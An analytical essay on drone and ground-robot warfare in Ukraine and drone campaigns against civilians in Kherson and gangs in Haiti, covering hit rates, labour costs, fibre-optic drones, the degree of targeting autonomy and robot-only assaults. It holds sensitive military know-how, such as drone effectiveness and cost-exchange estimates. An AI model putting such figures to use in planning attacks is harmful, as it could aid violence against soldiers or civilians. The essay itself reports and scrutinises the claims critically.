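If each drone has the same independent chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is one divided by that chance. At 15 percent a crew needs about 6.7 drones, and at 75 percent about 1.3. The difference grows if the crew needs a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, which takes 19 drones at the lower rate and three at the higher one.

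Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt takes four people 45 minutes, from preparing the drone to the end of the flight, for a total of three hours of labour. Suppose also that a two-person observing crew takes four hours to find the target, however many drones the pilots then use.

| Hit rate | Drones per hit | FPV crew's labour per hit | Including the observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 20 hours | 28 hours |
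| 40% (skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 7.5 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 hours | 12 hours |

Terminal guidance cuts the crew's labour per hit by 80 percent because each hit takes fewer flights. The crew still does all the same jobs on each flight, including fitting the battery, flying the drone most of the way and marking the target. The labour saving falls to 57 percent when observers are included, because terminal guidance does not help them find targets. For a skilled pilot, the total saving is only about a quarter.

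Actual use in 2026 suggests a smaller improvement. An American defence official quoted by NV expected Ukraine to make about 500,000 FPV drones a month in 2026. If all 181,000 hits in May had come from one month's production, a little over a third of the drones would have hit something, which is above the earlier 10 to 20 percent but far below 75 percent. This estimate is very rough, because other types of drone made some of those hits and drones do not always fly in the month they are built.

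The National Guard's figures suggest that an army uses the labour it saves to field more drone crews and make more attacks. According to Interfax-Ukraine, its units hit a target every six minutes on average in 2025 and every three minutes in 2026, while the number of drone crews grew by 66 percent from the start of the year. Doubling the hits with 1.66 times as many crews would mean about 20 percent more hits per crew. That estimate is uncertain because the two comparisons cover different periods, and in July the commander who gave the figures wrote that the number of crews had grown several times over since 2025. If that is right, each crew may have been making fewer hits than before. He also mentioned several hundred more crews in training or recovering from combat.

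So far, neither army has responded to better drones by employing fewer drone crews. According to Channel 24, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, estimated in 2026 that the number of Russian soldiers working with drones had risen from about 86,000 to more than 114,000 in four months, and that Russia wanted 168,000 by the end of the year. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) reports that Russia plans a drone squad in every platoon, a drone platoon in every company and a drone company in every battalion, and already has most of these units.

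A spokesman for the Ukrainian National Guard said in October that Russia had used more than 9,600 drones along the front in a day, compared with about 2,500 a year earlier, as Censor.NET reports in *Number of Russian drones on front lines has nearly quadrupled*. That is still only about one drone a day for every twelve people in Brovdi's count, many of whom are presumably observing, training, repairing, driving or resting rather than launching drones.

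Drones seem to save labour compared with other weapons. The Unmanned Systems Forces make up about 2.5 percent of the Ukrainian military and cause roughly a third of Russian losses, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Brovdi, summarised in Fakti.bg's *WSJ*. Drone crews are probably extraordinarily productive. But they rely on infantry in front of them to keep the Russians out of their dugouts, and those soldiers count in the figures as causing hardly any losses.

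Russia also still uses infantry, who now try to advance in small groups that slip between Ukrainian positions because large assaults with tanks attract too many drones. Fedorov told the New York Times that sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most infantry at the front. By late 2026, drones had changed how infantry moved and made their work far more dangerous, but both armies still needed soldiers to take and hold trenches.

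### Quicker training

Terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs, as well as saving time. An instructor told CSIS that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Pilots still have to fly the drone to within sight of the target, so Ukrainian drone schools also teach manual flying. But the software makes an average pilot much more useful because it handles the last few seconds, which took the most talent, especially against a moving vehicle.

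This may matter politically even if the crew stays the same size. A government that depends on a few thousand gifted pilots has to keep them willing to fight, because it cannot quickly replace them. If almost any soldier can do the job after a short course, a pilot who refuses an order has less bargaining power.

The largest labour saving in Bondar's study is in office work. Griselda, a Ukrainian program, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names, places and events, which used to take rooms full of people with headphones. Its founder, who has a product to sell, estimates that it reduces the labour by 99 percent. Software has taken over much of this desk job in the Ukrainian military while soldiers still fit propellers by hand. People usually predict the same order for the civilian economy, with desk work automated before manual work.

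### Cables instead of software

The most common answer to jamming in 2026 was the fibre-optic drone, a much simpler solution than AI. It unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line as it flies. The cable carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot also gets a much clearer picture, and hills and trees do not interrupt it.

Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers from August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio it calls unprecedented. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. It also copied the drones, and within months its military had approved more than 80 designs.

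Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. This counts against the view that the front is moving steadily towards autonomy. AI-guided hits rose tenfold in the same year, but a human pilot can steer a fibre-optic drone until the moment of impact. Bondar gave the reason for the shift at the CSIS event in 2025. AI was used on small attack drones mainly to overcome jamming, she said, and "AI is really hard. Let's be honest." Engineers found that they could overcome jamming by attaching the drone to a cable instead.

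A fibre-optic drone can also carry a guidance module, which might help a tired pilot. But if the cable keeps him connected throughout the flight, the army has less need to hand the final approach over to software. The pilot can also easily turn the drone away if he sees a child beside the target, which he cannot do once he has lost contact with a drone that steers itself.

Fibre-optic drones carry a heavy spool of cable, which leaves less room for the charge, and they fly lower and more slowly than radio drones. The cable can also snag and break. The Azov officer told Channel 24 that the Russians opposite his battalion probably still used radio drones more often, because of their longer range, although he found fibre-optic ones harder to count. But in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian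 president on defence technology, says that in November Russia expanded its use of a cable-controlled version of the Molniya drone on several parts of the front.

The National Guard's figure may not apply to the rest of the Ukrainian military. If it does, the most important technical change on the Ukrainian side in 2025 and 2026 made drone pilots better at their job without replacing them.

### How drones fail

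Software and cables help against only some causes of failure. Wind shortens drones' range or blows them off course, and fog, rain and snow hide the target from the camera. Vadym Sukharevskyi, a former commander of Ukraine's drone forces, also told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones.

Both armies also shoot drones down. Fibre-optic drones fly low and slowly, which makes them easier to hit, and the Azov officer says mobile gun teams destroy a considerable share of them before they reach their targets. Russian forces use such teams against Ukrainian drones too, according to Channel 24's *Ворог теж не стоїть на місці* (2026).

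Some of the defences are more automated than the drones they stop. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes a Ukrainian gun turret that automatically detects approaching drones, tracks them and predicts their path. A soldier presses one button to allow it to fire. More than ten units were using it. Ukraine also has interceptor drones that steer themselves to Shaheds after an operator has locked on, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026).

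Interceptors are easier to automate, as the Phalanx ship gun was, because few harmless things fly at the defenders, and shooting down a machine by mistake is much less serious than shooting a civilian. But interceptors still need many people. The National Guard had three times as many crews hunting Shahed-type drones in 2026 as the year before.

### Does any of them choose its own targets?

In March 2025 the CSIS study found no full autonomy on the battlefield; the systems in use typically did not find, select and attack a target by themselves. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine has used against Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator usually steered the final approach, using a plan of 15 to 20 pages written by people he had never met.

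By 2026 the Ukrainian military was using more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision to help attack targets, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Most of them probably automated only part of an attack.

| System | Who or what finds the target? | Who or what chooses it? | Who or what steers or aims at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
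| Ordinary or fibre-optic FPV drone | Observers and pilot | Pilot or commander | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Observers and pilot, sometimes with software | Pilot | Software |
| Interceptor with automatic homing | Air-defence crews | Operator | Software |
| Anti-drone turret | Software | Software proposes; a soldier allows the shot | Software |
| Hornet | Software, in an area that people choose | Unclear | Software |

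The Hornet drone comes closest to choosing and attacking targets by itself. Ukraine uses it to attack supply vehicles far behind the front, including on the routes to Crimea. Experts told the BBC in May that the Hornet could identify and track targets by itself after soldiers had launched it towards an area, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, said Ukraine could send hundreds of them to a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

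Brown did not say whether an operator watches the video and confirms the target. If nobody approves each attack, this weapon finds, selects and attacks vehicles without a person. The phrase "Use AI to direct them" could describe either arrangement, as could the UN panel's sentence about the Kargu-2 in Libya. A drone that can recognise a truck by itself may still need a person's approval before it dives, at least while its link works.

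LB.ua quotes the Ukrainian ministry as saying that AI makes strikes more effective, but that a human makes the decision to use them. This is probably accurate for the drones in the September trial, but it leaves open how specific the decision has to be. An officer who sends fifty drones to hunt for trucks along a road has made a decision without choosing any of the trucks. People had used the Harpy in this way, but against radars, which are much harder to mistake for something civilian than trucks on a road through occupied towns.

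Fedorov's comments, however, suggest that autonomous weapons were not yet in wide use. In July 2026 he told the New York Times that autonomous systems that attack targets would be the "next stage", after remote piloting and robots at the front. He was a former minister who had overseen these programmes and liked to advertise them, so he had little reason to play down an autonomous weapon that was already in wide use, though he may have had secrets to keep.

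Some drones in use in Ukraine by late 2026 could probably find, choose and attack vehicles or people without a person's approval, but the available evidence does not show that any regularly did. The Hornet's makers have trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, and in 2025 another Ukrainian company, ZIR, told CSIS that its software could find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. An army with such drones could stop requiring human approval without outsiders knowing, as with South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun.

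The difficulty of recognizing targets is probably the main practical reason to keep a person involved. The CSIS study claims that AI detects decoys and camouflage that fool people, but elsewhere it says that inflatable tanks and camouflage confuse the algorithms. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods of deception. ZIR's program sorts objects into categories that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, but soldiers in this war also ride in minivans, so correctly identifying a minivan is not enough to decide whether to attack it.

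## Armed ground robots, 2024 to 2026

Flying drones can kill the soldiers in a trench, but they can't stay there afterwards to stop others from moving in. A ground robot, an unmanned vehicle on wheels or tracks, might be able to. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko write in the CNN report *'Robots don't bleed'* that ground robots carry much larger loads than flying drones, keep working in bad weather and run far longer on a battery. At first, Ukraine used them mostly to deliver supplies and fetch the wounded. Since late 2024, its brigades have also sent them to attack Russian positions without infantry alongside. Officers, officials and journalists have called several of these attacks the first of their kind.

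### Lyptsi, December 2024

On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only robots and drones. He did not say when the attack took place, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*.

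The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with the unit's officers. Their commander gave them a week to prepare. They rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. The attack took an hour or two and used about 30 drones, including ground robots with explosives or machine guns, FPV drones and larger bombers. Each had its own operator. Counting planners and support staff, just under 100 soldiers took part, or about three for every machine.

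An infantry assault also needs planners, drone pilots and drivers, so the robots did not create all of that work. Still, the attack does not seem to have saved much labour. Its benefit was that none of the 100 people involved had to cross open ground under fire.

Mud hindered the robots more than Russian forces did. One robot carrying explosives got stuck on the way to its target and a machine-gun robot got stuck on the way back, a sergeant says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*. Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished, secured the position, and still held it in February 2025.

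The attack was new because it coordinated armed ground robots with flying drones. Nearly everything known about it comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) describes the attack, but qualifies the account with "reportedly" and attributes it to the spokesman.

### Two prisoners in summer 2025

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. The brigade called this the first confirmed successful assault by unmanned machines alone (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*), although Khartiia had claimed such an assault seven months earlier.

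Infantry had already stormed the position twice and failed, and soldiers had died. According to a later brigade statement in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, an AFP report, the brigade then sent four robots, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives. The first blew up the entrance to the bunker. The second drove up and stopped outside. The Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) reports that flying drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner.

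Unlike the attack at Lyptsi, this one took prisoners. The first robot's explosion made the threat from the second believable, but taking prisoners required an operator to understand the cardboard sign and not detonate the second robot. The two Russians then walked into captivity, much as a man in Schelling's "come-along" hold walks himself to jail. If one of them had been unable to walk, someone would have had to go and get him.

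Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the operation, told CNN that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", which is true only if the robots' explosions are not counted as shots. Video of the surrender makes this attack better documented than the one at Lyptsi, but the video comes from the brigade itself, and CNN's reporters say the claim that the attack was a world first is hard to corroborate. The brigade's original statement also says that its forces afterwards secured the fortifications and a belt of trees beside them, so infantry were probably involved.

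According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the first recorded surrender to a ground robot was probably a different one, when three Russian soldiers gave themselves up near Lyman in January 2026.

### The capture announced in April 2026

Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* reports that President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, captured a Russian position using only drones and robots. About two days later, the 3rd Assault Brigade said the capture had taken place in summer 2025. It was the attack with the cardboard sign, so the July 2025 surrender and the capture announced in April 2026 were the same operation rather than two separate advances.

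Zelensky had reason to bring it up again. He was about to meet European leaders and wanted to sell Ukrainian weapons or trade them for others, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*.

In February 2026 Russian troops were using a thick-walled school in Kupiansk as an ammunition store and a base for drone crews, with nets over the windows to keep Ukrainian drones out. Ukraine's Khartiia Corps sent robots on a snowy night, when Russian drones would struggle to see them. One robot fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows. Two others blew up in or near the building, at least one of them carrying more than 500 pounds of explosives. The school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, according to the Ukrainian lieutenant who planned the attack. His operators were in a city far from the front. The Ukrainians took no prisoners and did not need to occupy the ruin.

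In July 2026 a Ukrainian assault regiment published film of robots with heavy machine guns attacking Russian positions. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, citing The Moscow Times, reports that Russia's defence ministry also described Ukraine using two machine-gun robots near Orikhiv, in the south. This was probably the same attack, which would make it one of the few such attacks that both armies have acknowledged.

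### Twenty-eight robots

The largest reported attack became public through Russian claims to have defeated it. On 1 November 2026 a pro-Russian blogger posted film of drones hitting Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman. Four days later a Russian military channel listed 28 robots in the force, of which 18 carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The channel said Russian troops had spotted the robots and destroyed them with FPV and bomb-dropping drones.

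*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) treats the attack as confirmed and as the largest of its kind. *28 robots for an assault?* (Defence24, 2026) is more cautious, probably rightly. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not commented, and the number of robots, the exact place, the outcome and the absence of infantry were unconfirmed. The film is edited, and Axe himself notes that it doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

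Channel 24 called this the first assault in history to use only robots, almost two years after Lyptsi. Only the size was new.

| Attack | What was new | Who reported it | Evidence from anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Armed ground robots and drones attacking together without infantry | Khartiia Brigade | Little; later accounts rely on its officers |
| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Two prisoners | 3rd Assault Brigade | The brigade's video; the claim to be first is hard to check |
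| Capture announced in April 2026 | Nothing; it is the summer 2025 attack | Zelensky | As above |
| Near Orikhiv, July 2026 | Film of an attack by robots with heavy machine guns | A Ukrainian assault regiment | Russia's defence ministry described two such robots there |
| Near Lyman, late October 2026 | 28 robots at once | Russian military channels | Film of robots being hit; number and outcome unconfirmed |

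Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because ground robots are cheap and the next 28 may get through. Some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars. But the drones that stop them are much cheaper. Suppose each robot cost $20,000 and the Russians needed seven $1,000 FPV drones to destroy one, roughly what an ordinary 15 percent hit rate implies. Ukraine would have lost $560,000 worth of robots to $196,000 worth of drones. It would still prefer that to losing 28 soldiers, but it could not win by repeating the exchange.

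Axe says the attack took place in daylight. At Kupiansk the robots had the cover of darkness and snow, and bad weather also helped the robot that held off Russian troops for 45 days.

### The 45-day defence

In late 2025 Zinkevych's unit, NC13, used one robot with a heavy machine gun to defend a stretch of front for 45 days. "Only the UGV system was present at the position," he says in Kirichenko's Atlantic Council article, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). According to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*, the robot was a DevDroid TW 12.7, which an operator can control from up to 15 miles away. Russian troops were trying to advance in weather that hid them from flying drones. The robot fired on them from several positions, and Zinkevych says they never worked out what was shooting at them and never hit it.

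Every 48 hours the robot drove back to a team more than two miles behind the line, who recharged it, reloaded the gun and did light maintenance. Over 45 days, that makes about 22 trips and at least 90 miles of driving. None of these accounts explains what guarded the position while the robot was away. The Russians evidently did not take advantage of these brief absences, perhaps because they did not know the robot had left.

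The robot passes one of the three tests. It was unmanned, since nobody was at the position. It was not autonomous in choosing targets or firing, because a person did both remotely. Software may have done some of the driving, since LBC says the robot can handle rough ground automatically. It was not unattended, because people tended to it at least every two days. The fixed guns on the Gaza fence also had remote operators and needed people to reload them, but this robot could drive to the people who reloaded it, so they did not have to come to the front.

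Kirichenko, LBC and CNN all describe the mission without saying how many soldiers the robot replaced. A commonly repeated estimate is four to six, which would be reasonable for a small infantry post but should be treated as a guess.

If the post would otherwise have had five soldiers, all five would be out of the most dangerous place. The maintenance team faced less danger than soldiers at the post would have, but it was still only a few kilometres from the Russians, well within range of their FPV drones.

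The saving in labour is smaller and depends on how many robots the team looks after. Two operators working twelve-hour shifts could run one robot remotely around the clock. If three mechanics served only that robot, the post would take five people, the same as before. If the same mechanics looked after six robots, each robot would need two operators and half a mechanic, and the army would save half the labour. The robot also saves the work of carrying food and water to the post. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that robots don't even need "logs delivered to build shelters".

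Ukrainian officials tend to treat these two kinds of saving as the same. NC13 claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych explains in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) that this is the number of people whom robots replaced on combat missions. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two exploding robots instead. Most of those eight would usually have survived, so the number of lives saved must be far smaller than 6,000.

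The figure of 6,000 looks high even as a count of people replaced. According to the interview, the unit carried out more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months, as well as more than 400 strikes. If none of these overlapped and each replaced eight people, the total would be about 4,500. The 6,000 may cover a longer period.

### What most ground robots do

Most Ukrainian ground robots are used for transport rather than combat. The defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The total for the ten months was 171,253.

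The ministry does not publish separate figures for supply and evacuation, but the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) says the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. There is also no national total for combat missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published in September, puts the number of assaults by robots with gun turrets at "dozens". NC13, which is supposed to be the leading unit, accounts for 163 operations and sabotage missions, about 0.1 percent of the ministry's total. Even if twenty other units had each done as many, combat would make up about 2 percent.

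Deccan Herald's much higher figure for combat is almost certainly a mistake. The newspaper says the army carried out more than 9,000 missions in March with robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but the ministry counted 9,072 supply and evacuation missions that month.

The rapid growth in missions came at first from more units getting robots. According to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026), the number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit work out at 64 in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was not running more missions.

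The totals also leave out failures, since units log successful missions and earn points for them, as they do for drone hits. A Ukrainian officer cited in the Lowy Institute article said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. At that rate, each delivery would take five attempts on average, and the four failures would not appear in the statistics.

Supply robots nevertheless seem to save a lot of work. The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, says its robots have moved about 3,300 tonnes in 15,700 missions, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. Nobody outside the corps has checked these numbers. If they are right, the average mission carried about 210 kilograms, roughly what ten soldiers could carry at 20 kilograms each. People still have to load the robot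 and unload it at the front, and a wounded man who can't climb on needs another soldier to lift him.

Mine clearance may save even more. Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles* reports the corps's claim that robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, a job that would have taken two companies of engineers a week. The robots remove about 60 percent of the anti-personnel mines in the corps's area. The work is dangerous and the terrain is rough, but like the early factory robots' jobs, it involves little handling. Soldiers presumably still remove many of the remaining mines, though the corps does not say.

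### Replacing a third of the infantry

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has made the best-known forecasts about robots replacing infantry. He and his deputy, Maksym Zhorin, have given several versions of them.

| Month in 2026 | Who | This year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Biletskyi, in Glavred | About 30% fewer infantry at the front | Up to 80% fewer |
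| April | Biletskyi, in Glavcom | A third of the corps's front-line infantry | Up to half, on some parts of the front |
| October | Zhorin, in Novyny.LIVE | 30% fewer, already achieved | About 70% of an infantryman's tasks |

The long-range figure has moved between 50 and 80 percent in seven months, so it is probably a rough guess. Its meaning also shifts between tasks and soldiers, and taking over 70 percent of a soldier's tasks doesn't remove 70 percent of soldiers. A soldier has less to do if a robot brings his water and lays his mines, but he still has to be in the trench. Both officers say robots cannot replace infantry completely.

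The 30 percent forecast has apparently come true early, but the evidence is thin. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, from 11 September, reported that the corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of the year. A month or so later, Novyny.LIVE reported that the corps had already cut its infantry at the front by 30 percent. It attributes this claim to Zhorin but doesn't quote him making it. The report doesn't give the number of soldiers before or after the cut. It also covers only one corps, whose commander is unusually keen on robots.

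As in South Korea, the number of soldiers has been falling for reasons unrelated to robots. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they were supposed to have. A unit of 600 infantrymen that lost 180 to wounds, exhaustion and desertion and got no replacements would have 30 percent fewer infantry even if it had no robots, though robots might help it keep holding its part of the front.

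Reuters found that most of NC13's members used to be infantrymen. They now work at screens in a command centre, while mechanics prepare the robots in a workshop nearby. This work is much safer than serving in the infantry, but the army still needs people to do it.

### Can a robot hold ground?

Critics of the idea that robots can replace infantry accept that robots can destroy a position or stop people from crossing a field, but doubt that they can hold ground afterwards. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to do this, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Kirichenko argues that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and stay in them.

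People who work with the robots largely agree that they can't yet replace infantry. Novyny.LIVE reports that a platoon commander in the Third Army Corps, whose unit operates the robots, told Army FM it is still impossible to hold a position "without an infantryman". His remark carries more weight than the same one from an outsider because he has good reason to promote the robots. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that robots have trouble with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

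A robot can only shoot at what its camera shows, and the camera is close to the ground. The robot can't look behind a door that opens towards it, go down a ladder into a cellar or rebuild a collapsed roof. It also depends on a link to its operator. Axe describes crews fitting several links to each robot because any one can fail.

In the 45-day defence, a robot kept the Russians out for longer than many soldiers could have endured. This shows that a hidden machine gun can stop small attacks in bad weather. Because the Russians never found the robot, the defence is much weaker evidence about a robot that the enemy has located and can attack with drones every day.

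Few soldiers physically occupy the front. Livingstone reports that in some sectors at most 12 hold between five and ten kilometres. They can't be in every trench, so they mostly watch for movement and call in drones and artillery. A robot with a camera and a gun can do much of that. If holding ground only means making it too dangerous for the enemy to cross, robots can already do part of the job, and a corps could thin out its infantry without giving up land.

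But Russian infantry slips through these gaps. Once two or three men have got past the guns and into a cellar, making the surrounding field more dangerous does not get them out. A large enough bomb can, as at Kupiansk, but not if the army wants to keep the building.

Ukraine's practice in 2026 also supports the critics. During Operation Vivaldi, its offensive near Lyman, the Third Army Corps used robots to clear mines and attack dugouts, and dropped them behind Russian lines from large drones. By October it claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres. Biletskyi said that drones and robots "always lead the way ahead of the infantry", so infantry still followed them.

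Fedorov, the former defence minister, hopes to change this. In September 2026 he launched a project called the Army of Robots, which aims to take a Russian position within twelve months using no infantry, only robots and drones that work together under shared algorithms. A Ukrainian brigade says it did this in 2025, so he may mean an attack that needs far fewer operators. According to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), he also wants human-shaped robots to reload machine guns and replace batteries at the front. For now, people do both jobs, so an armed robot has to drive back to them or they have to go out to it.

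## Drones used against civilians and gangs

Both armies in Ukraine use small drones mostly against soldiers. Two recent campaigns show how well drones work for a different purpose, frightening civilians or criminals into obeying. Since 2024 Russian crews have attacked residents of the Ukrainian city of Kherson with drones, and since 2025 a Haitian government task force has flown explosive drones against the gangs of Port-au-Prince. People steer the drones in both places, so the campaigns are evidence about unmanned weapons but not much evidence about autonomous ones.

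### Kherson

Russian troops seized Kherson in March 2022 and withdrew across the Dnipro river that November. The river has been the front line there since, according to Meduza (2025). In the summer of 2024, Russian crews on the left bank began flying small drones over the water to attack people in the streets. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that most of the drones are cheap commercial models. Some are FPV drones, and others drop a small explosive and fly back.

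Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) describes an attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two who was cycling to an appointment on 28 September 2024. A drone took off from the roof of a house, followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped an explosive that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. Covered in blood and riding on flat tyres, she kept cycling towards an underpass.

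Artillery had been hitting Kherson since 2022, but a drone operator can follow a single cyclist down a road, which a gun crew across the river can't do. Operators have to watch the person they are following, so it is very hard to argue that they mistook her for a soldier or were aiming at something else.

Investigators also had unusually good evidence from the cameras, because Russian operators posted many of their recordings on Telegram. Human Rights Watch analysed 83 videos and interviewed 36 survivors and witnesses, and matched some of the videos to their accounts, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. A UN-appointed commission of inquiry used more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews for its May 2025 report, according to the Kyiv Independent. By October it had interviewed 226 people and established the exact location of 247 incidents, according to Euromaidan Press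 (2025). Because operators choose which videos to post, the recordings are much better evidence of what they intended than of how often they attacked or missed.

The casualty counts cover different periods and areas. Inkstick attributes 30 deaths and nearly 500 injuries between June and December 2024 to 45 attacks that Human Rights Watch documented. That would be about 12 casualties per attack, far too many for small explosives aimed mostly at individuals, so the figures probably cover all drone attacks in the city. The UN commission counted roughly 150 civilians killed in about a year, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*. Meduza reports that by mid-2025 UN monitors had verified more than 3,000 civilians killed or injured by drones in the whole war, 62 percent of them (about 1,900) in the Kherson region. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held areas accounted for 89 percent of the national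 total.

In May 2025 the UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians were murder as a crime against humanity. That crime requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The commission found that the attacks were both, and that there was "a coordinated state policy", according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (2025). Brovko and Kovalenko write in *UN* that the main purpose was to intimidate the population and that the drones hit ambulances.

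In October the commission extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of riverbank in three regions. It added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had created what the United Nations in Ukraine called "a coercive environment that has forced thousands to flee". A commission of inquiry can't convict anybody, and Russia denies targeting civilians. But the commission also found that units under one central command had used the same method along the whole stretch, so the attacks are hard to explain as the work of a few undisciplined crews.

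### Who left Kherson

Many residents stayed indoors in clear weather to avoid being seen from the air, and shopped in rain or fog, when small drones fly badly. The city hung nets over some streets. Human Rights Watch says that some residents call the attacks a "human safari" and that many people have left the two areas where drone attacks were most frequent.

The number of people who left because of drones is uncertain. Local officials gave Meduza no figures for Dniprovskyi, one of the worst-hit districts. Kherson's population fell from about 280,000 before the invasion to perhaps 60,000 to 70,000 by 2025, but most of those who left did so before the drone campaign began, because of the occupation, the shelling and a flood in 2023. The commission's figure of "thousands" is a safer measure of how many people the drones drove out, though those districts were under artillery fire too.

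The number of Russian operators is not publicly known, but a rough calculation suggests it could have been small. There were about 530 casualties between June and December 2024, or 2.5 a day. If, for illustration, one flight in ten hurt somebody and a crew of four made five flights a day, five crews, or 20 people, would have been enough. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, it would mean that about 200 soldiers made tens of thousands of people afraid to cross the road.

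Those crews could not have worked alone, however. They flew their drones from a riverbank that other Russian soldiers held, with artillery behind them. Without those soldiers, Ukrainian troops could have crossed the river and driven the crews away.

### Haiti's task force

The Haitian government began using explosive drones in March 2025, when a coalition of gangs was threatening to take the whole capital and bring down the transitional authorities. Diego da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told RTVE in *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026) that officials saw the drones as a last resort, because they could reach gang strongholds that police found very hard to enter.

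Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a task force of Haitian police officers and foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the security firm Blackwater. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus sent nearly 200 people on a one-year contract and that the task force operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) still put the number at almost 200 in December 2026. One of its sources said the contractors kept out of sight in a closed hotel in the city centre.

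It is unclear how many of the 200 fly drones. The drones send live video to operators, who control the flight and the explosive, according to Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026). The organisation knows of no other country where police operations have repeatedly used small drones armed with explosives.

It counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, an average of 8.8 per operation. The deadliest operation killed 57. A single operation may use several drones, so Il Post may be wrong to read the average as about eight deaths per drone. The number of operations roughly doubled, from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January.

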